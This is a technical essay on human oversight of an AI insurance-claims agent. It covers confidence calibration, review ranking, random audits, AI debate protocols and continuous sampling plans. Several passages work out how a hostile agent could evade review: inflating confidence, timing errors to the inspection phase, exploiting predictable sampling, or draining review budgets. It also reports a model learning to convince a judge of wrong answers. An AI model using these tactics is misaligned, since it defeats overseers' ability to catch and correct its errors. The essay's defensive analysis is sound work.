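*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on questions about synthetic documents similar to those a claims agent reads. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave every answer a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, so a rule that sent answers below 90 to review would have flagged none of them. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, the six models together gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80. That figure fell to about 50% with revised scoring, because the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong.

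Newer models don't always give more accurate probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated probability and result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than someone would by guessing at random and stating chance-level confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the most recent.

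The office should ask the agent for a confidence score after it has made its decision. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 50% before it worked on them and 79% after.

This approach fails on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess an author's age from the writing. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers, so reviewing the least confident answers first would have caught no more errors than reviewing at random, or fewer. Underconfidence is a milder problem. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a 90% confidence threshold sent 82 of GPT-6 Luna's answers to review, and only seven were wrong. But those seven were nearly all of its errors, and at the claims office's prices, finding one error in every 12 reviews would still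 be worthwhile.

### Ranking by what a review would change

If reviewers are always right and every error does the same harm, the value of reviewing a claim is proportional to the chance that it is wrong, so the office should review the least certain claims first. That order can be wrong if reviewers can make mistakes.

Suppose the agent wants to pay for the ambiguous bathroom leak, with a 45% chance that paying is wrong, and a review would move that chance to either 30% or 49%. The office would pay either way, so the review is worth nothing. On a second claim, the chance that paying is wrong is 20%, but a reviewer who calls the garage would move it to either 2% or 92%. One time in five, the call reverses the decision and saves an expected $3,360, so the review is worth about $670. Ranking the claims by uncertainty would put the bathroom leak first for review, even though only the second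 claim benefits from it.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this value *boundary regret*. It is the expected loss from keeping the model's decision after hearing the reviewer's opinion, and it is zero unless some possible opinion would change the decision. They prove that it equals the value of consulting the reviewer. To estimate it before consulting the reviewer, they predict from each case what the reviewer is likely to conclude and how much that conclusion would be worth.

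They tested it on 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, which makes 25 pairs of reader and condition. The majority of the other four radiologists served as the truth. With all errors equally costly, the rankings produced these gains:

| Share of cases reviewed | Boundary regret | Uncertainty | Reader's extra knowledge | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
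| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 20.2 |

The figures are extra correct decisions per 100 cases. "Reader's extra knowledge" ranks cases by how much the radiologist's opinion would improve the prediction, even if the decision would stay the same. It did much worse than plain uncertainty, while boundary regret corrected 14% to 19% more decisions than uncertainty did.

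When a correct call on a diseased patient was worth five times as much as one on a healthy patient, the threshold for treatment fell from one half to one sixth. Ranking cases by plain uncertainty then achieved only 72% to 83% of the gain from ranking by boundary regret. But ranking by distance from the new threshold came within 5% of boundary regret at every budget, and did slightly better when half the cases were reviewed. When the values were reversed, the radiologists could hardly ever change a decision, and no ranking gained much. So when some errors are worse than others, an office can get most of the benefit by measuring uncertainty as distance from the threshold that those differences imply, which is much easier than predicting what each reviewer will conclude.

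The X-ray model made errors far more often than the claims agent. Even random review corrected about four decisions for every ten cases reviewed, so the study doesn't show how much boundary regret would help when errors are rare. The study also had all five radiologists' opinions on every image, whereas the claims office has reviewers' conclusions only for the claims it chose to review. Predictions based on those claims may not hold for the ones it let through because the agent was confident.

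### Testing the queue itself

An office that reviews its least certain claims can also spend a small part of its budget checking whether that approach misses errors. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) presents a method for doing this in computer security. When a new kind of attack appears, a detector may classify it as harmless with high confidence, so the attack never reaches the reviewers. PairAudit flags cases whose classification is unusual given the classifications of connected machines. In a claims office, a similar check might flag forty claims from one garage that each look fine individually.

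The method works like this for a budget of 10,000 reviews:

1. Rank claims by uncertainty and provisionally assign the budget to the top 10,000.
2. Pick about 3,300 claims from outside this queue that look suspicious for other reasons, and pair each with a claim in the queue that it might replace.
3. Draw 250 pairs at random and review both claims in each.
4. Count the pairs in which the agent was wrong only on the new claim, and those in which it was wrong only on the old one.
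5. Make the remaining replacements if they have at least a 95% chance of catching more errors. Drop the idea if the chance is below 5%, and otherwise test more pairs.

The first test takes 500 reviews, or 5% of the budget, and reviewers also correct any errors they find during it. Tao and Jiang tried the method on four security datasets, each with one kind of attack that the detector had never seen, and on a dataset of physics researchers where the replacements were a bad idea. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases.

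| Dataset | Errors corrected, uncertainty queue | Errors corrected, PairAudit | Budget used before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 225 | 328 | 5.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 5.0% |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 5.1% |
| TON_IoT | 383 | 463 | 6.9% |
| Physics researchers | 1,120 | 1,097 | 5.2% |

On the security data, PairAudit corrected 21% to 77% more errors than the uncertainty queue, even after accounting for the test. On the physics data, it rejected the replacements after 66 labels in every run. The test resulted in 23 fewer corrections there, whereas making the replacements without a test would have resulted in 257 fewer.

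These results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively. An older ranking, Trust Score, corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of the four security datasets but did worse than the uncertainty queue on the other two. PairAudit also assumes that every review takes the same effort and that reviewers make no mistakes. The testing step seems more broadly useful than the way of finding suspicious cases, because an office could use that step to try out any new ranking.

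### Random checks of accepted claims

PairAudit can find confident errors only if something about them looks unusual. To find others, the office has to review some accepted claims at random. Without these reviews, it is back to apple tasting, where it learns whether a claim was correct only by reviewing it, and it can't tell when the threshold has become too low. Random selection also works if the agent has learned to report high confidence to avoid review, because the selection ignores the confidence score.

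If the office checks different kinds of claim at different rates, it has to weight the errors it finds, as in selective sampling, by dividing each count by its review rate. Suppose it reviews 1% of accepted windscreen claims and 5% of accepted fire claims, and finds two errors in the windscreen claims and six in the fire claims. The weighted estimate is 200 windscreen errors and 120 fire errors. From the unweighted counts, fire claims would look like the bigger problem.

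In the easy year, checking 1% of the 90,000 accepted claims costs $180,000 and catches about five of the 500 errors, which is about the same as the adaptive rule's audit floor. If reviewers found five errors, the office would estimate 500 in total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 160 to 1,170. If the total doubled to 1,000, reviewers would find about ten, but an alarm set to sound at ten found errors would go off only 54% of the time, even after a full year. If the total rose to 2,000, the alarm would almost certainly sound.

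The check is better at revealing a single new fault, such as the misprinted flood exclusion, because a reviewer may recognize the problem from one example.

| Wrong decisions caused by the fault | Loss | Chance that a 1% check finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $200,000 | 39% |
| 100 | $400,000 | 63% |
| 300 | $1.2 million | 95% |
| 500 | $2.0 million | 99% |

On average, a lasting fault causes 100 wrong decisions before a check finds one, at a cost of $400,000. A higher checking rate would find the fault sooner, but the checks would cost more. If the office expects one such fault a year and can fix it after seeing one example, the total cost is lowest at a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the office spends about $270,000 on checks and loses about the same amount before it finds the fault. If reviewers need to see three examples before they recognize a pattern, the cheapest rate rises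 to about 2.6%.

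## Checking a long argument by sampling its parts

So far, a reviewer could settle any claim for $200, but some outputs are too large for that. Suppose the agent recommends paying $2 million for a lifelong injury, and its reasoning draws on thousands of pages of medical records. A specialist might need months to read them all, so the office needs a way to test the recommendation by checking a small part of it.

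One approach is *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system defends an answer, a second attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement until a person can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version.

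### Flaws that nobody can find

The critic in that example knew where the flaw was. In 2020 Beth Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, which both debaters can know to be false although neither can find the flaw. Suppose Alice, the defender, says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. To win, Bob, the critic, has to pick a range that contains one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

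Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem with protocols in which the defender writes out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. This gives up much of the benefit of debate. To defend a program, for example, the defender would have to document every piece of code.

### A limit on fragility

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that lets Alice give a short argument, but only if a few small errors could not easily overturn its conclusion. It works like this:

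1. The overseer sets the number of rounds $d$, a ceiling on fragility, and a rule for combining evidence, such as a majority vote.
2. Alice gives an answer, splits it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Alice loses at once if those answers don't support the conclusion under the rule.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above the ceiling, Alice loses.
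4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
5. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with Alice's answer to it.

Suppose a scientific claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, Alice must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. A sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so if Bob picks one of the papers Alice counted at random, the chance that she counted it wrongly is at least 1/4. The inverse of this minimum chance, 4, is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, written $\rho$.

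The general definition covers any rule for combining evidence. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then $\rho$ is the smallest total that achieves this:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every overturning set } B.$$

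The injury claim needs support from a majority of 99 medical records. If Alice says that 66 support it, overturning the conclusion means reversing 17 of them, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says that only 50 support it, reversing any one is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and $\rho$ is 50. When a conclusion needs all $q$ sub-claims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$.

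Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form an overturning set. Their total weight is at least 1 out of $\rho$, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The protocol can therefore deal with obfuscated arguments without Bob having to know which answers are wrong. With a ceiling of 4, Alice could divide the possible factors of the 600-digit number into at most four ranges per round. After three rounds, the 64 ranges would each still be far too long for a person to check.

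### The cost of each extra level

If every split has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Suppose each medical record depends on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 measurements, so that $d$ is 3. If $\rho$ is 4, the probability is at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64. A person who checked everything would judge $99^3$ measurements, or about 970,000. In general, checking everything takes $q^d$ judgements, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per split.

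If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. The office repeats the debate enough times to expose a false claim with a given probability. The table assumes the same split at all three levels and a cost of $200 per final judgement.

| Sub-claims said to be true, out of 99 | $\rho$ | Debates for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim | Cost |
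|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | 22 | $4,400 |
| 80 | 2.6 | 50 | $10,000 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 174 | $34,800 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 2,306 | $461,000 |
| 50 | 50 | about 374,000 | $75 million |

In the last row, random debates are worse than a complete check, because the office could judge all 125,000 ($50^3$) supporting measurements for $25 million.

Testing even a sturdy argument is expensive relative to ordinary claims. In the 66-record case, one debate exposes a false claim about 1.7% of the time. If the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the first debate pays for itself only when an error would cost more than about $230,000, so debate may be worthwhile for the $2 million injury claim but not for a $4,000 one.

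Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the facts turn out to be, needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ human judgements. For $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ levels and 95% accuracy, it needs at least 58. The limit holds even if the checker can see every sub-claim in advance and Bob helps honestly. With fewer judgements, there is some set of answers that would overturn the conclusion and that the checker would probably miss. The bound applies to each argument separately, so it is low for a sturdy claim and high for a fragile one.

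Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that sturdy conclusions sometimes don't need a second AI system. If a conclusion stays the same when any small share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers changes, one AI system can prove it to a judge who spot-checks on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers. Their method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can invent sub-claims during the debate. Bob's weights also make each check more likely to find a false record. In the 66-record case, a draw from the 66 finds one 26% of the time, compared with 17% for a draw from all 99 records.

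### Who sets the ceiling

The overseer fixes the ceiling before the debate, but Bob learns the actual sensitivity of each split from Alice's answers. The protocol uses what he learns to accept or reject the split and to choose the next sub-claim, but not to decide how many debates to run. An office with a ceiling of 4 would therefore run about 190 debates on every three-level claim, even if Alice says that all 99 records agree, in which case 22 debates would be enough.

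The proof works for any ceiling, so the office could make the protocol more adaptive by having Alice name a ceiling for each claim and then running as many debates as that ceiling requires. If she named a low ceiling for a fragile argument, she would lose as soon as a split exceeded it. A high ceiling would lead to more debates, and the office could refuse any claim that needed more than it was willing to run.

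Reducing the number of debates partway through is riskier. Alice could give sturdy splits for true sub-claims and fragile ones for false sub-claims. Most debates would follow the true branches, so the office would see mostly sturdy splits and might stop too early. The first split is an exception because every debate starts from it. If its sensitivity is 2.6 and the ceiling is 4 for the two levels below, one debate has at least a 1 in 41 chance of exposing a false claim, instead of 1 in 64.

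### Counting what the judge reads

A different line of theory gives much smaller numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with $s$ steps, this takes

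$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. With a million steps it comes to about 23, and 20 of those bits only tell the judge where to look. Some problems require nearly this many, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach at most about $2^\ell$ different places.

The 23 bits and the minimum of 58 judgements are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about Bob. The bit count is for debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can find the faulty step without help. Li and colleagues assume that Bob can learn the facts only by consulting human judgement, and they count every consultation. If Bob could recognize the forged record in the injury file, one $200 review would settle the dispute, but when nobody knows where the flaw is, the office pays for at least 58 judgements.

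The bit count also depends on the length of the computation, not on how fragile the argument is, so a claim with 99 supporting records takes as many bits to judge as a claim with 50. Reading a bit may take a second, but a specialist may need an hour to decide whether a medical finding is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions of human value as open problems.

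### Guarantees on average

The prover-estimator protocol, first published in 2025, was an earlier response to obfuscated arguments. In each round, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's sub-claims is true. Alice picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. A human judges the final estimate, and Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting Bob's errors.

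Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only slightly off and Alice gains little. In the original form of debate, Bob would have to find the false sub-claim.

The theorem guarantees that, under its conditions, training that reaches the right equilibrium produces an Alice that answers all but a small share of questions correctly. An office could learn that its agent is right on 98% of large claims, but not whether the $2 million recommendation is correct. The newer protocol can test that one recommendation to any chosen level of confidence.

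Training should also be easier with the newer protocol, because honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the older protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof allows Bob computing power that grows with $2^{3q}$, which is manageable for a handful of sub-claims but impossible for 99.

Both protocols restrict Alice to the same class of sturdy arguments. The definition of that class needed a correction in July 2026, after three of the researchers found an error in the original theorem.

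### True claims that fail

If exactly 50 of the 99 medical records support the injury claim and all 50 are genuine, the insurer owes the money, but Alice would still lose under a ceiling of 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the prover-estimator protocol can also reject true claims when the arguments for them are fragile, because a judge can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones without much more work. But a fragile argument doesn't help Alice win with a false claim.

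Alice needs only one sturdy argument, and more evidence can give her one when the claim is true. If the claimant supplies another 100 records and 85 of them support the claim, then 135 of the 199 records support it and $\rho$ falls from 50 to 3.75. More evidence doesn't lower $\rho$ when the conclusion depends on a long list of requirements. For example, a claim might be payable only if the policy was in force, the customer had paid the premium, the accident happened during the term and no exclusion applies. These four requirements give a $\rho$ of 4, and ten would give a $\rho$ of 10, however good the evidence for each one.

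Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Judges who make mistakes

The theory treats human judgement as an *oracle* whose answer to a given question never changes and counts as the truth. If reviewers consistently misread an exclusion, debate will lead to the answer that follows from their misreading.

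Random mistakes cause a different problem. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates, so the office could no longer treat one loss as proof. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. With three judges who err independently, her chance of losing at least once falls to under 6%, but this takes three times as many judgments. To allow for judges whose answers vary, the 2024 protocol samples the answer to a disputed step many times. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol's formula for the number of samples, which gives about 20 million when the constant for the computation's sensitivity is 1.

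Judges don't err independently if a debater's style sways them all. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about which suspect in a detective story was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

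Debate can still help people who start with a wrong belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still very far from an oracle, but these topics were outside the judges' expertise, so a specialist judging one narrow point should do better.

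Mistaken verdicts can also do disproportionate harm when debaters learn from them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems on which debaters can limit themselves to $m$ mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge errs in $k$ rounds, any learner can be forced to make on the order of $mk$ mistakes. In ordinary online learning, $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. If $m = 10$, then 200 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 2,000 mistakes, while 200 wrong labels would add a little over 200.

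*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer texts, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

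### Selective debate

Since debates take a lot of resources, an office would want to hold them only where they are likely to matter. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. It proposes formalizing "selective debate" as one way to find out, and lists this among questions on which it knows of no prior work.

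Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, offer a partial answer. In their system, LASE, a lead model answers alone and stops if it is confident. Otherwise a second model challenges the answer, and more models join only if the lead model is still unsure. LASE matched the accuracy of full debates among several models while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model. But it has no human judge, and it skips debate whenever the lead model is confidently wrong, so it has no bound on regret.

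One way to get such a bound might be to borrow from selective sampling and give every claim at least a small chance of a debate. But a debate gives a much weaker label than a review does. If Alice loses, the office knows the claim is false or too fragile to test, but if she wins a single three-level debate under a ceiling of 4, a claim that had a 5% chance of being wrong may still have a 4.9% chance.

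The office could also use the ceiling on fragility to decide when to abstain. Instead of rejecting the injury claim with 50 supporting records, it could mark the claim as unresolved and pay a specialist to read the file. The claimant would then no longer lose a valid claim because the evidence was finely balanced. But the office would need a budget for full reviews, and Alice could use up that budget by presenting many claims in a fragile form.

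## Relaxing inspection after a clean record

For ordinary claims, which a reviewer can settle for $200, the office could review a smaller share of the agent's decisions after a run of correct ones and return to full review after a mistake. The Medicare trial similarly offers home health agencies spot checks after six months of compliance. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s, and statisticians soon worked out how much damage a producer could do by exploiting them.

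### Dodge's plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge published a *continuous sampling plan* for goods that come off a production line one at a time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it as a plan for "belt" production. In the claims office it works like this:

1. Review every claim until $i$ claims in a row are right.
2. From then on, review each claim with probability $f$.
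3. When a reviewer finds an error, correct it and go back to step 1.

Suppose $i$ is 100, $f$ is 10%, and the agent makes independent errors at a constant rate $p$. Quality engineers say such a process is in *statistical control*.

Each cycle of the plan has a stretch of full review followed by a stretch of sampling. During sampling, each error has a chance $f$ of reaching a reviewer, so the agent makes $1/f$ errors on average, up to and including the first one the office finds. The other $1/f - 1$ get through. With $f$ at 10%, nine errors get through per cycle on average, whatever the error rate.

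The error rate does affect how long a cycle lasts. The sampling stretch takes $1/(fp)$ claims on average. For the full-review stretch, let $c = (1-p)^i$ be the chance that $i$ claims in a row are right. Each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability $c$, so the office finds $(1-c)/c$ errors on average before one succeeds, which takes $(1-c)/(pc)$ claims. Dividing the missed errors by the length of the cycle gives the share of all claims that are wrong and get through:

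$$\frac{1/f - 1}{\frac{1-c}{pc} + \frac{1}{fp}} = p\,\frac{(1-f)\,c}{f + (1-f)\,c}.$$

| Agent's error rate | Share of claims reviewed | Errors that get through, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 99.98% | 0.002% |

The last column peaks at about 1.1%, when the agent is wrong on about 2.1% of claims. If the agent is worse than that, fewer of its errors get past review because it spends nearly all its time under full review. The office can therefore limit missed errors without knowing the agent's error rate.

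The limit is expensive to meet at the office's prices. With an error rate of 0.5%, the plan costs $3.1 million in reviews and prevents about 77 errors, worth $310,000. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) surveys work showing that if quality is constant and costs are proportional, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything when the error rate is above the break-even point and nothing when it is below. Sampling can be cheapest only when the error rate moves above and below that point.

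The plan is also oversensitive, because one error brings back full review. A variant called CSP-2 brings it back only if a second error occurs within a set number of sampled items. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes both versions and applies to data and records as well as goods. It requires a process that can produce stable quality and a sampling method that gives every item an equal chance of selection.

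### Switching rules for batches

Many buyers inspect goods in batches. An inspector takes a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. *Switching rules* then decide how strict the next inspection will be. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) uses three levels:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
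| Normal to tightened | Two batches out of five or fewer in a row fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass with few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to no further acceptance | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

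Losing a level is easier than gaining one. After the last change in the table, the supplier has to fix the problem before inspection can resume. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later military standard, also requires a correction, along with five good batches, before inspection returns from tightened to normal.

The international version has similar rules, but a supplier reaches reduced inspection with a running score of at least 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The stated purpose of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) was to induce suppliers to maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches. The new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a stage in which inspectors skip some batches entirely. Both the producer and the product must qualify, and a mandatory annex sets out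 how to choose the batches at random.

These rules assume that a supplier's past batches are a guide to its next ones, and that the pressure of inspection leads the supplier to improve. But a supplier might improve only while inspection is strict.

### A producer who knows the phase

In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that Dodge's plan still limits the defects that get through when quality varies, but the limit is different. In the worst case, the producer makes only good items under full inspection and only bad ones under sampling.

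In the claims office, such an agent gets 100 claims right, which ends full review as quickly as possible. It then gets every claim wrong until a reviewer finds an error, which takes $1/f$ claims on average. Nine errors get through per cycle, as before, but the cycle now lasts only 110 claims. The share of all claims that are wrong and get through is

$$\frac{1/f - 1}{1/f + i} = \frac{9}{110} \approx 8.2\%.$$

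The agent can't do better than this. The office has a 10% chance of catching each error made during sampling, so on average no more than nine get through before it finds one. Full review lasts at least 100 claims, and correct decisions during sampling would only lengthen the cycle. Among agents of constant quality, the worst also gets nine errors through per cycle, but each cycle takes about 826 claims.

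Over a year, the hostile agent gets about 8,200 wrong decisions past the office, at a cost of $32.7 million. The office spends another $18.4 million reviewing 92% of all claims, and the agent's decision is wrong on every claim the office skips. Reviewing every claim would have cost $20 million in total.

The office's raw records look reassuring because reviewers find only one error in every 101 claims they review. The weighting used in selective sampling would reveal the true figure of ten wrong decisions in every 110. Hryniewicz describes a safeguard in a 1988 military standard that suspends inspection when full inspection goes on too long. It would not help here, because this agent always ends full inspection in the minimum number of claims.

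Hryniewicz notes that critics often call Lieberman's case unrealistic. White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models*, a paper on continuous sampling plans, computed limits for this case by letting "Nature" choose when to submit defective items, and Hryniewicz's survey describes this opponent as an all-knowing "evil demon". A stamping machine cannot find out which phase the inspector is in, but an AI agent might be able to if reviewed claims come back with comments or take longer to be paid.

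Without that kind of timing, a change in quality does much less harm. A measure from 1964 puts an upper limit on the extra defects that get through, beyond what the constant-quality limit allows, when a process running at an acceptable level suddenly gets worse. With $f$ at 10% and $i$ at 100, that limit is about eight extra errors per drop in quality, or $34,000. The hostile agent is so costly because it repeats the drop about 900 times a year.

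### Plans that resist timing

The office could raise $i$ so that an agent needs a longer clean run to return to sampling. Bringing the hostile agent's share down to 1% would require a run of 890 clean claims. But an honest agent with a 0.5% error rate would then seldom finish a run, and the office would review 91% of that agent's claims.

The office could also relax review in steps. Under one plan from the 1950s, it reviews 10% of claims after the first clean run, and 1% after 100 more reviewed claims are right. Any error it finds brings back full review. An agent that waits for the 1% rate before misbehaving gets 99 errors through, but it first needs 100 correct decisions under full review and about 1,000 more under the 10% rate. Including the 100 claims it gets wrong, the cycle lasts about 1,200 claims, so the agent gains almost nothing from the lower rate.

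In 1945, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz noticed that Dodge's limit fails when quality varies, and proposed a different kind of plan. The office would divide its claims into groups of, say, 10,000 and review one random claim in every ten. If it found 12 errors in a group, it would review all the remaining claims in that group. Each error found by sampling corresponds to nine missed ones on average, so the expected number of missed errors is at most 108 per group, however the agent times them. This limit holds only if the agent can't tell which claim in each ten the office will pick.

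| Plan | Share reviewed, honest agent with 0.5% errors | Most errors through, constant quality | Most errors through, hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge, $f$ = 10%, $i$ = 100 | 15.5% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Dodge, $f$ = 1%, $i$ = 100 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 49.5% |
| Dodge, $f$ = 10%, $i$ = 890 | 91% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Two steps, 10% then 1% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Wald and Wolfowitz, 12 errors per 10,000 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

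The Wald and Wolfowitz plan makes it harder for the agent to benefit from timing its errors, because every error counts until the end of the group. Under Dodge's plan, 100 correct decisions clear a mistake from the agent's record. But the Wald and Wolfowitz plan responds more slowly to honest failures. If the agent suddenly started getting every claim wrong, up to 108 errors would get through, compared with about nine under Dodge's plan with $f$ at 10%. The two-step plan could let through about 99.

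### Hiding the phase

An agent that knows the rule, including $i$, can work out when full review must have ended, even if it can't see whether the office is reviewing everything or sampling. After 100 correct decisions in a row, the office must be sampling. If the agent can't time its errors at all, the constant-quality limit of 1.1% applies.

The agent could therefore alternate between 100 correct decisions and a burst of $b$ wrong ones. It doesn't know when a reviewer catches it, so it wastes some of each burst on claims that the office is reviewing in full. The share of claims that are wrong and get through is

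$$\frac{(1/f - 1)\left(1 - (1-f)^b\right)}{i + b}.$$

With the office's numbers, the best burst is 25 claims long and the share is 6.7%. So hiding the phase reduces the damage by less than a fifth. Hiding $i$ as well helps more. If the agent gets 200 claims right between bursts to be safe, the share falls to about 3.7%.

It helps even more to review claims in a different order from the one in which the agent decided them. The office could collect a month's decisions, shuffle them and then apply Dodge's plan. The agent could still choose how many errors to make in a month, but not where they fall in the sequence. The limit would be close to 1.1% again, plus at most about nine errors a month if the office begins each month by sampling. This delays review, so either claimants wait for their money or the office pays claims before reviewing them.

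Batch inspection has a similar advantage, since the inspector samples the batch after it is finished. Suppose the office reviews 50 of the week's 2,000 claims under reduced inspection and accepts the batch if at most one is wrong. Even if the agent knew the inspection level, a batch with 10% errors would have only a 3% chance of being accepted, compared with 74% for a batch with 2% errors.

The most important secret is which claims the office will review. Hryniewicz lists inspecting every $n$th item as one acceptable way to sample. But if the office reviewed every tenth claim, an agent that noticed the pattern could get those claims right and all the others wrong. Reviewers would never find an error, so full review would never return, even though 90% of claims would be wrong. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, analysed the safer method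 of deciding at random, separately for each item, whether to inspect it. Lieberman's 8.2% depends on a random draw that the producer can't predict.

### A benchmark for gaming repeated audits

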